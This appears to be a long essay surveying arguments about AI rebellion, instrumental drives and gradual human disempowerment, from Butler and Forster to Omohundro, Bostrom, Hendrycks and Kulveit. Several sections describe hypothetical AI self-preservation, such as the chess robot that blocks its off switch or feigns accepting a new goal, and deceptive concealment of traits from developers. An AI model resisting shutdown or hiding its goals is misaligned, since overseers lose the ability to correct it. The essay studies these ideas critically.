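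Salib and Goldstein concede the second step, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) addresses the same period as their proposal, before AI systems could count on winning a conflict. A lower chance of winning weakens an AI's motive to fight, so its choice depends heavily on what it expects to get by cooperating. Bargains may therefore be useful for a while. The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that conditional friendliness is no easier to build, which he supports only by saying that he finds it difficult to see why it would be easier.

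### Rebellion and the films

By the time Yudkowsky reaches rebellion itself, he needs only two paragraphs. His heading is "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". In the draft that Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that April, rebellion was "just plain silly". The argument applies what he has already said about selfishness:

1. People resent exploitation and low status because their ancestors lived in tribes where politics decided who ate and who found the best mates.
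2. An AI has no such ancestors.
3. The word "rebellion" implies a hidden, burning resentment.
4. So a dangerous AI, whatever else it does, does not rebel.

This claim is about motive and does not make AI less dangerous. In the same passage, Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to exterminate humanity. The only thing he calls "guaranteed" is that the AI won't first make a speech about how humans, like the dinosaurs, have had their time.

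The list of film clichés that follows also amounts to an argument. Film AIs know nothing about tears or laughter, and when they ask, they don't understand the answer. Yet they want to win arguments, and the evil ones feel a need to justify themselves. A good AI that turns evil acquires every nasty human emotion at once. An AI that showed no reaction to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator. If Yudkowsky is right that these machines behave like emotionally repressed humans, then the writers removed the emotions that show on a face and overlooked the rest, and their films are evidence about people. He calls two of the clichés fairly realistic: a spaceship's computer that can beat any of the crew at chess, and a newborn AI that takes over the global computer network in five minutes. The list also mocks films in which every AI, however primitive, understands ordinary language,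 but that entry is dated because fluent conversation is now one of the most common things AI systems can do.

### Diabolic and golemic wishes

In older stories about genies, devils and golems, orders go wrong in two ways. In a diabolic wish, the servant understands the order but resents it, so it picks a reading that fits the words and hurts the speaker. For example, it turns someone who asks for a long life into a Galápagos tortoise. In a golemic wish, the servant bears no ill will but doesn't understand what the speaker meant, so it digs a ditch ten miles long or polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper.

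Yudkowsky pictures the possible readings of an order as a region of space. Those that fit both the letter and the spirit lie close together in the middle, and those that fit only the letter lie around the edge. Malice pushes a servant towards the edge, while a golem may land anywhere. He uses this picture against what he calls the "adversarial attitude", the habit of treating an AI as a person who might betray its makers:

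1. A diabolic reading requires a servant with resentments of its own, which an AI would not have.
2. A golemic reading requires a servant that fails to see what people want.
3. Minds don't misread their own wishes in either way. Someone who decides to cross the street doesn't pave it over, or spend the rest of a lifetime crossing it.
4. So programmers should build an AI that arrives at the wishes a well-meaning person would have, instead of wording orders ever more carefully for a servant that doesn't share them.

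Yudkowsky keeps some safeguards, because radiation can flip a bit in memory and programmers make mistakes. He expects a Friendly AI to understand why they are needed and help build them. But he thinks layers of restraint matter only once an AI has stopped wanting to be Friendly, and that by then its makers have already lost.

The two kinds of wish leave out a machine that understands exactly what people meant and bears them no grudge, but does something else because what they meant is not its goal. This machine differs from the broom in Wiener's example, which is a golem. Yudkowsky mentions such machines only briefly, as the subject of some of the better speculations, but they became the standard example in AI safety.

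### The willing servant and the paperclip maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that example its best-known form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He observes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, "with no desire whatsoever to revolt". In the next sentence he imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would strongly resist any attempt to change this goal. Both examples rest on the premise that artificial minds need not have human motives. The paperclip maker turns the earth into factories, though it resents people no more than the willing servant does.

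Even the willing servant could be dangerous. Bostrom's wording allows it to serve "humanity or some particular human", and a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one person could endanger everyone else. Elsewhere in the paper, he warns against building one that serves only its creators or whoever commissioned it.

According to Bostrom, the paperclip maker would care whether people change its goal because an agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of becoming a different agent. An agent that wants X has a reason not to become one that wants Y, since the change would make X less likely. Bostrom presents this as good news, because an AI with a friendly goal would stay friendly, just as a true friend wants to go on caring, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants paperclips. It also assumes a mind with a clearly identified top goal, which Bostrom doubts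 humans have. He recommends building AI systems that do have one, so that their friendliness will last. This is a big risk, because a mistake in the goal would last just as long.

### A chess robot and its off switch

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the general case that a system with a harmless goal may do harm through its instrumental goals. Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. He explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a robot designed with too little care would resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He assumes only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

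In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. More resources, more copies of itself and better algorithms would all lead to more or better chess, and a different goal would lead to less. The word "drive" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests hunger or fear. Omohundro recalls listeners telling him that he was anthropomorphizing, or that his argument applied only to evolved creatures. He replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies.

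Some numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that the robot plays ten games a day and would last another 1,000 days, and that its owner means to switch it off for good tonight. If the robot cooperates, it plays today's ten games and then no more. It could instead give up today's games and spend the time bolting a steel plate over the switch. Let $q$ be the probability that the plate keeps the owner out. Blocking the switch leads to more chess when

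$$q \times 10{,}000 > 10, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > 0.001.$$

A chance of one in five hundred would be enough. The calculation has no term for fear of death, love of freedom or dislike of the owner. But to the owner standing in front of the steel plate, the robot looks much like Radius refusing the stamping mill.

The difference in motive shows when circumstances change. If the owner wants the robot off only for the night, it loses a few games at most and has little reason to fetch the plate. If a better robot is coming to replace it, its response depends on its exact goal. A robot whose goal is for good chess to be played would help carry in its replacement, whereas one whose goal is to play good chess itself would still block the switch.

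The owner could also offer to spare the robot if it accepts a new goal and spends half its time on checkers. Normally, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist this change because it would then play less chess. But a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse, and here the robot would play 5,000 games of chess if it accepted and only ten if it were shut down. It might therefore accept, or pretend to, whereas a servant with a grudge could well refuse on principle.

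The sum counts only chess, so a designer might address the problem by making the robot's goal count other things too. If the goal treated defying its owner as a loss equal to 20,000 games, the robot would cooperate however strong the steel was. Omohundro says he has seen no evidence that designing good goals is extremely hard, but he warns that simple fixes tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. This robot, for instance, might make sure its owner never gets the chance to give the order.

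It is less clear how many systems would reason like this. Omohundro appeals to a theorem in economics about agents with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money, and other people can exploit this. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro expects self-improving AI systems to end up this way. But the theorem doesn't specify which outcomes an agent prefers, and a robot could consistently prefer to let its owner switch it off. So the drives depend on the system having goals that don't mention its owner, and most simple goals don't.

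An AI might still have a rational reason to make itself truly resentful. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent in a conflict may gain by rewriting its goals to value revenge, even when revenge harms the agent, and letting its opponent see the change. The opponent then has to believe the threat. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would have no use for an instinct to retaliate. He considered it a defect that the instinct would operate regardless of the circumstances, but a deterrent works best when nothing can call it off.

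### Indifference instead of malice

Within a decade, writers on AI risk routinely opened by contrasting the danger they described with a machine revolt. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dismiss the "robot rebellion", in which AIs develop "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status", as science fiction. They think the more plausible danger is that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. They cite Omohundro for this, and add that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, because people who saw through it would destroy it before it could reach its goals.

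Amnon Eden co-edited a 2013 volume of essays for and against the idea that AI will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world. In *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), he reports that most of the essayists who discussed the risks explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising, and that nearly all serious accounts attribute the danger to indifference. For example, people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and hunters killed off the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. Eden also complains that critics keep attacking film plots, sometimes attributing them to writers who had disowned them.

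Eden gives no count of the essays, and as an editor he was not a neutral observer. But his report is good evidence of how these writers wanted readers to understand them. He is also more cautious than Yudkowsky and colleagues about Omohundro's argument for the drives, noting that it covers only a restricted class of systems, such as those that improve themselves and maximise a utility function.

### The missing urge to dominate

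Film plots are where a well-known objection to takeover fears begins. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, opened Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* with HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Their premises are close to Yudkowsky's:

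1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. The wish to survive, which leads to the wish to dominate, comes from natural selection.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI would not want to take over the world, and the fear that it will do so by accident is misplaced.

They support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. They suggest that the urge to dominate in animals is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They would rather people worried about AI weapons and lost jobs.

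All of this supports only the conclusion that an AI would not want power for its own sake. An AI could still resist being switched off in order to achieve some other goal, as the chess robot does when it bolts a plate over its switch so that it can keep playing. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but the robot is serving the goal its owner set. They also cite Asimov's First Law, but stating a rule doesn't settle whether a machine would follow it in the way its makers intended.

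*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025) contains a better reply to Omohundro than the one about elephants. Maarten Boudry doubts that advanced AI systems need any life goals of their own, and has come to think that talk of AI "goals" is misleading. A system that isn't trying to accomplish anything has no reason to keep itself switched on. But people want machines that finish long jobs, and a machine that keeps working around obstacles until the job is done has a goal in the only sense Omohundro's argument requires.

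### Selection and the breeding of dogs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, denies the premise that AI systems escape natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out the argument of his 2023 paper before answering it:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits.
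2. AI systems meet these conditions. Companies make different models, build new ones from old ones, and abandon those that lose in the market.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances.
4. So competition among companies and armies will tend to produce selfish AI systems.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions for selection, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary in temperament, inherit it, and leave more or fewer puppies because of it. Yet breeders have made most dogs meek, because a dog that attacks people usually dies or doesn't get to breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Hendrycks knows the difference between natural and artificial selection but sets it aside as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry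 and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting what AI systems will be like.

Biologists usually judge whether a species is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By this test AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5 succeeded GPT-4 because people built it, not through natural selection. Developers can compete without losing this control. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on it. Developers understand little of what goes on inside their models, but that isn't decisive either. Breeders worked for centuries without any knowledge of genes, although their crops occasionally became poisonous.

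Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because armies might select systems for lethality as some owners breed dogs to fight. Breeding also has limits. Boudry notes that dogs still bite, and that pigs and cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He wonders whether AI developers should aim for something like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants diners to eat it and recommends the best cuts. AI developers do have one advantage over pig breeders, since AI systems have no wild ancestors whose instincts would have to be bred out.

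A more serious problem is that breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters" without applying it to deception, but it fits rather well. An AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide the traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish AI would do this, so the objection is circular. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot isn't selfish. If its owner scrapped every robot that seemed too interested in chess, it would have a strong reason to hide its interest. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental goals outside the scope of their paper and say that other kinds of deception could still be catastrophic.

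Yudkowsky anticipated much of this dispute in 2001, when people kept telling him that only evolution could produce AI, so an AI would end up with human instincts. He answered that a programmer who bred AIs by testing them would probably get something that cared about solving the problem in front of it, not something selfish. His answer is consistent with Boudry and Friederich's view on selfishness, but it isn't very reassuring, because a machine that cares only about passing the test also has a goal that leaves people out.

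Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that go feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Friederich worries more than Boudry does about dangers unrelated to evolution.

### Motives learned from human text

Yudkowsky's case against the revolt depends on the premise that complicated human instincts don't materialise in source code. This is still true of code that people write, but nobody writes the behaviour of a large language model line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model can predict text, most of which came from people with the motives evolution gave them. A model that learns to predict what an insulted man says next has to capture something about how insulted men behave, even though the model itself did not evolve.

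Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He expected an AI to read archives of the internet and find thousands or millions of hints that people punch back. In a footnote, he allowed that "a fairly stupid AI" might retrieve this response from its memories of human literature. He thought such an AI would understand so little that it might equally well strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it. He treated human writing as a source of facts that an AI would consult to pursue goals it already had, and did not consider an AI whose whole character came from what it read.

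Taken literally, his guarantee about speeches has therefore failed, since a chatbot will write the one about the dinosaurs for anyone who asks. But this proves little about the chatbot's motives. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a model may use what it has learned about resentment only to predict resentful people. The writing matters more when the model can also act. If it takes on the role of the wronged servant and acts accordingly, its owner is locked out whether or not the model feels anything.

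The remedies would differ, though. A model that is playing a role might stop behaving harmfully if its developers gave it a better role or trained it on different stories. The chess robot would continue, because its behaviour never depended on a story. Further training for helpfulness has the same weakness as breeding, since it works only on what the developers can see.

The 2001 argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Intelligence does not bring resentment with it, and a mind without resentment is still possible. But a developer who trains a model on human text can no longer assume that human motives will be absent unless somebody adds them. The same applies to the survival instinct, which Zador and LeCun argued AI would lack.

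The bargain that Yudkowsky rejected also looks a little better now. He could not see why conditional friendliness would be easier to build than unconditional friendliness. But human writing is full of people who return kindness for kindness and injury for injury, so a model trained on it might learn to make its friendliness conditional without anyone intending it to. It might just as easily learn forgiveness, which people have also written about at length.

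## People kept or managed by machines

Samuel Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would need somebody to oil them. Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand who had read Darwin. On 13 June 1863 the Press published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor that he signed "Cellarius". The letter describes life under machines as very comfortable, then calls for every machine to be destroyed.

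### Butler's letter

Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. He says the watch descends from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. People keep the designs that serve them and drop the rest, and this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves. Butler thinks this power will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race", and he concludes that people are building their own successors.

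Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, which reprints the letter, introduces these successors as "hostile creatures". They are nothing of the kind. Butler's machines feel no jealousy, greed or ambition, and nothing disturbs their calm. He expects people to become to them what horses and dogs are to people, and his reasons for thinking that this would be pleasant run roughly as follows:

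1. Machines cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves, so people have to do it for them.
2. If people died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in Britain died.
3. People are kind to the animals they depend on.
4. So machines will be kind to people, who will probably live better than in their present "wild state".

Butler supports the third step by pointing to how people treat horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, and adds that meat-eating has given the lower animals far more happiness than it has taken away. It is hard to believe he meant this seriously.

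Butler knew that the first step holds only for a time. Machines depend on people until their "reproductive organs" develop. People very much want that to happen, and machines were already helping to make other machines when he wrote. Once machines can build and mend each other, they have no reason to be kind. Yudkowsky objects that friendship as a bargain lapses when one side has nothing left to gain, and his objection applies here too.

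In the second-to-last paragraph, Butler demands "war to the death" against machines of every sort. This is strange, because he has just told readers that they will be better off. He probably objects to their status rather than their treatment, since he describes the people who already tend machines as slaves. He also anticipates the objection that society could not manage without machines. If that is true, he says, "the mischief is already done" and people have accepted their bondage.

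That answer is clever, but it would apply equally to drains. People who cannot give something up depend on it, but it may not control them. Butler's version still supports a narrower point, that by the time most people want to stop using a technology, stopping may harm them more than they can bear.

### The degeneration argument in *Erewhon*

Butler later worked the idea into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after a professor wrote a treatise against them. In the preface to a later edition, Butler recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the professor warns that the change will come too gradually to ever shock people into fighting.

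The argument about degeneration comes from a second Erewhonian writer, who defends machines. He regards them as extra limbs, and a spade as a longer forearm. His one serious worry is that they make people too equal. A weak man with a machine does as well as a strong one, so he survives and has weak children. Eventually the human body might become a useless remnant attached to its machines.

This is poor biology, because selection of this kind would take many generations and a body that suits an easy life is not inferior in any absolute sense. A cruder version, popular at the time, assumed that people who don't use their muscles or minds have children with weaker ones. The zoologist E. Ray Lankester drew a similar lesson from parasites. Biologists long ago dropped that assumption, and the children of idle parents are born with much the same abilities as anyone else's.

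Without the biology, the argument is more alarming because skills could be lost faster, but less alarming because they could be relearned. People pass on cooking, surgery and self-government by teaching, so a society could lose any of them as soon as one generation fails to teach it. The next generation could learn it again, provided that somebody still knows how or wrote it down, and that nothing prevents them from learning.

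Comfort alone is therefore not degeneration. Most people today cannot shoe a horse and are no worse off for it. The family that forgot how to make soup has a problem only if the robot breaks down, or if they want to change the menu and can't. The important question is whether they could still get out of the arrangement, and what they would have to give up to do so.

### Forster, Campbell and Williamson

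In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and can hardly get out. Each has an identical room with artificial air and light, and they mostly talk through the Machine. A young man named Kuno walks up and down the railway platform outside his room until he regains a sense of what "near" and "far" mean. He trains his arms, climbs a forgotten ventilation shaft and reaches the surface, where the Mending Apparatus finds him and drags him back. Some time later the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to go outside. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer study their subject, but nobody else minds much.

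Forster adds breeding to Butler's account. Officials examine every infant at birth and destroy those who promise to be strong, on the ground that an athlete would never be happy in their society. A committee refuses to let Kuno become a father because it considers him the wrong type. The people in Forster's story therefore count as domesticated even by the biologists' strict definition. Their weakness comes from deliberate selection, so Forster's account doesn't depend on the mistaken idea that idle parents have weaker children.

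Forster's Machine also lacks the kindness of Butler's machines. Kuno tells his mother that people exist only as blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". Forster shares Butler's premise that machines need people but draws the opposite conclusion, that this need gets people only permission to live. The Machine has no evident wish to hurt them either. It develops, as Kuno puts it, "but not on our lines". When it breaks down, nobody knows how to repair it, and the people underground die.

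According to NYU's commentary *The Machine Stops*, Forster wrote the story of the same name as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells". Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, reads it as expressing anxiety about a society increasingly dependent on machines. Both descriptions suit the story, which is about people's habits and gives the Machine itself hardly any character.

In two stories, John W. Campbell described people left idle by machines. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), which Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* describes, people build machines that think and work without them, and most of mankind is "quite useless" by the time aliens invade. "The Machine" appeared in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, according to Telltale Books' *The Machine*. In this story, an intelligent machine built to help people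 has looked after them for so long that they do little except play. It decides that its help is harming them, and leaves.

Unlike Butler's machines or Forster's, this keeper cares about what people are able to do as well as how comfortable they are. That makes their dependence reversible, though people who have never grown food suffer terribly when it ends. The machine alone decides to end it, because it thinks independence would be good for them. If it had thought otherwise, they would have gone on playing. In the two sequels, aliens conquer the survivors and breed them like livestock, until the breeding produces humans able to rebel.

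In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which Campbell published in *Astounding* in 1947, people cannot get rid of the robots that look after them. The robots follow a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and put the guarding first. Since almost anything can hurt somebody, they take over driving and the use of kitchen knives, and discourage most sports. They also count unhappiness as a harm and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, who built them to end war, tries to shut them down but fails, and after an operation he no longer sees what was wrong with them.

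In Williamson's story, a machine imposes on people the situation that they reach through their own laziness in Forster's. It does so by pursuing the goal its maker gave it, so the story also fits the misdirected-goal framing, with overdomestication as the result. Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing, would justify much of what these robots do. If a designer put obedience first instead, people could send the robots away, but the robots would also obey an order to hurt someone.

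### Pets and domestic animals

The idea passed from magazines into remarks about real computers. In November 1970, *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Sparrow takes as his starting point another line from Darrach's quotation of Minsky, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

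Minsky later said that the article had misquoted him. His best-known complaint is about a different line, a forecast that a machine would match an average human's general intelligence within three to eight years, so it is unclear whether he also disputed the remark about pets. The remark is therefore best described as one that Darrach attributed to him. It differs from Butler's letter, in which people are protected because they are useful to the machines as working animals. Pets lack that protection, which is why people would have to be "lucky" to be kept.

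A longer argument about dependence came from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995, after he offered to stop the killing if it was published. In a few paragraphs near the end, he supposes that machines can do everything better than people can and considers two cases.

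In one of Kaczynski's two cases, people let the machines make the decisions. Society becomes more complicated, the machines' decisions turn out better than people's, and people accept more of them. Eventually nobody is able to make the decisions that keep society running, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski does not imagine that people would hand over power on purpose or that the machines would seize it. In the other case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else's work. It might kill everyone else or, if it is kind, feed them, give them hobbies and treat anyone who is dissatisfied. Kaczynski wrote that such people might be happy but would not be free, and compared them to domestic animals.

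The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to intelligent machines, quoted these paragraphs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named their author only afterwards. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read them in Kurzweil's book and quoted them in the same way in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", his April 2000 essay in *Wired*. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous, and one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. But Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, and argued that scientists should give up certain kinds of research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology.

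Kurzweil and Joy held back Kaczynski's name, which made readers judge the argument before they could judge the man. This was fair to the argument, but it also separated a few calm paragraphs from their purpose, which was to justify a revolution against industrial society. The paragraphs don't justify one, because if people slide into dependence through many small decisions, they can also change course that way, at least until the machines become impossible to switch off. Kaczynski gives no reason to think that violence would help before then. Nobody needs to cite him for the idea either, since Butler had already described how people gradually lose any way to turn back, and Wiener had explained how they lose control of decisions they can no longer follow.

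Kaczynski's first case also has a gap, because people who accept the machines' decisions for their better results might stop accepting them when the results get worse. Their dependence would continue only if they couldn't tell that the results had worsened, couldn't do anything about it, or had come to prefer the worse results. Later writers have tried to show how each of these could happen.

### A kind keeper with unchecked power

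Suppose that the results never get worse. Sparrow argues that people would still have lost their freedom. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination by three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it

- can interfere
- on an arbitrary basis, meaning as it pleases and without having to consider the other's interests
- in choices that the other is in a position to make.

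On this definition, a master who never interferes still dominates people. A government can interfere without dominating anybody, but only if citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Pettit also suggests an everyday test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to fail this test because they would always have a motive to please it.

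One reply is that a friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a good civil service. Sparrow grants that this has some merit. But most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would keep asking only as long as it chose to. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm people would not make them free, because freedom requires that the AI be unable to act against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and notes that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

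By this standard Butler's machines are weak masters. As long as a steam engine needs stoking, the stokers can go on strike.

The argument depends on how much this kind of freedom is worth. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably prefer being cured by an unaccountable AI to dying free, and Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be right to become an AI's pets, as long as they see this as a threat and not a promise. Choosing dependence is different from having it imposed, but one generation's consent would not bind its children, who would be unable to reverse the choice. The argument is also narrower than the fears in fiction. It does not address people growing soft or ignorant, and it does not apply to a nation that could still switch its machines off.

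### Assistants that change what people want

An AI does not need to be anyone's master to reduce people's control over their lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, consider systems that seek no power and do exactly what their users intend, which is roughly what most safety researchers are trying to build. They reason as follows:

1. People's intentions have causes, among them biology, upbringing, other people and whatever their devices suggest.
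2. An AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences can do so by serving them, or by moving them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.
3. Unless the AI's goal penalises the second method, a sufficiently capable system will tend to use it.
4. People will not reliably notice, because they feel in control when what happens matches what they expected, wherever the intention came from.
5. So developers must make the preservation of human agency a separate goal, even at some cost in usefulness.

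The fourth step draws on neuroscience. According to one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of a movement, compares it with sensory feedback, and produces a feeling of agency when the two match. This comparison works well for distinguishing moving one's own arm from having it pushed, but it cannot detect that someone else planted the idea of moving.

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated the process with artificial agents that learned from the rewards of their choices. An assistant recommended some of these choices, but it was truthful and never forced one. Chance biases could still grow, and when the assistant could affect the agents' values, it changed them drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences.

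That result sounds surprising, but a rough calculation shows one way it could come about. Suppose that life pushes a person's tastes by one unit a day in a random direction, while an assistant pushes by only 0.02 units, always in the same direction. After $n$ days, the random pushes have mostly cancelled out and typically add up to about $\sqrt{n}$. The assistant's add up to $0.02\,n$. The assistant has had the larger effect once

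$$0.02\,n > \sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > 2500,$$

or after about seven years. At no point would the person have felt a push worth resisting.

Real people are not much like these agents. They get bored and contradict their advisers, and their friends also influence them steadily, sometimes in the opposite direction. The simulations show that such a drift could happen, but not that it does. A change in what somebody wants is also not always a loss, since good teachers change their pupils' tastes all the time. Mitelut and colleagues therefore need a way to tell whether someone's options have widened or narrowed, and they admit that even defining agency is a hard theoretical problem.

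Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, not people, will increasingly have to judge which interactions preserve human agency in the long run. This remedy is a little awkward, because people would then rely on AI to tell them whether they rely too much on AI. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest a simpler remedy, a fixed limit on how far a system may influence its users' values, which people could at least understand and check.

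### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies something like Butler's first premise to companies and governments. It argues that these institutions treat people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because the institutions cannot run without human work. The protection that comes from being needed for work is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work, people will lose this protection, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

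The economy is the clearest case. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, consumer spending made up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share had stayed near 60% for more than a century. A customer can reliably buy coffee because thousands of people, from farmers to baristas, earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money too. AI could undo this in stages:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper at most tasks. A company can copy it for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train and comes with taxes and safety rules.
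2. Companies that insist on human workers and human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
3. Expecting this, people and employers invest less in human skills, which makes it harder to keep humans in the work.
4. Wages fall, and households have less money with which to influence what companies produce.
5. Land and energy go to whoever pays most, which is no longer people.

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, good wages today are weak evidence of safety.

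They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path in which capable AI is widely adopted, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer pay for what they need to survive. Since no single system or event causes the harm, the paper looks for safeguards mainly in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

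Owning the machines might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. This is a good precedent for relative disempowerment but a poor one for absolute disempowerment, because very few aristocrats starved.

The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to carry them, and AI could change this. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, helped the communities that held them. An idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas, partly to each other, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. AI could also try far more variants and find persuasive ones faster than people learn to resist them.

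Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as an early sign of this. Users shared its outbursts, the conversations entered the data on which companies trained later models, and some unrelated models would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is weak evidence that ideas no longer need people to spread them, because it spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

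States have depended on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. This dependence gives people some power over their rulers, since taxpayers can stop cooperating and soldiers can refuse to shoot. AI could supply the revenue and staff the police, and could detect a protest before it grew. It might also write laws too complicated for people to follow without its help. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

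A small calculation shows why the size of people's contribution matters. Let $T$ be the yearly revenue a government gets from its citizens' work, $d$ the fraction of it that repression would destroy, and $c$ the yearly cost to the rulers of respecting people's rights. A government that cares only about money will respect those rights as long as

$$d\,T > c.$$

With $T = 100$, $d = 0.2$ and $c = 5$, repression would destroy 20 to save 5. If AI takes over most of the work and $T$ falls to 10, repression would destroy only 2 and still save 5. The condition doesn't include revenue from AI, so a much richer government could have a stronger reason to take rights away.

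Most governments care about more than money, and some rentier states are free. Norway remained a democracy after it grew rich from oil, but it was already one before the oil was found. This suggests institutions can outlive the need that helped create them, if they are strong enough when the need disappears.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct each other, because influence between them runs in both directions. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for instance, but industries can also influence the state. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both law and culture. A state income would also leave people dependent on a government that does not need them, even if it kept them fed.

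Their remedies include

- measuring how many major company decisions AI makes
- requiring human oversight of critical decisions
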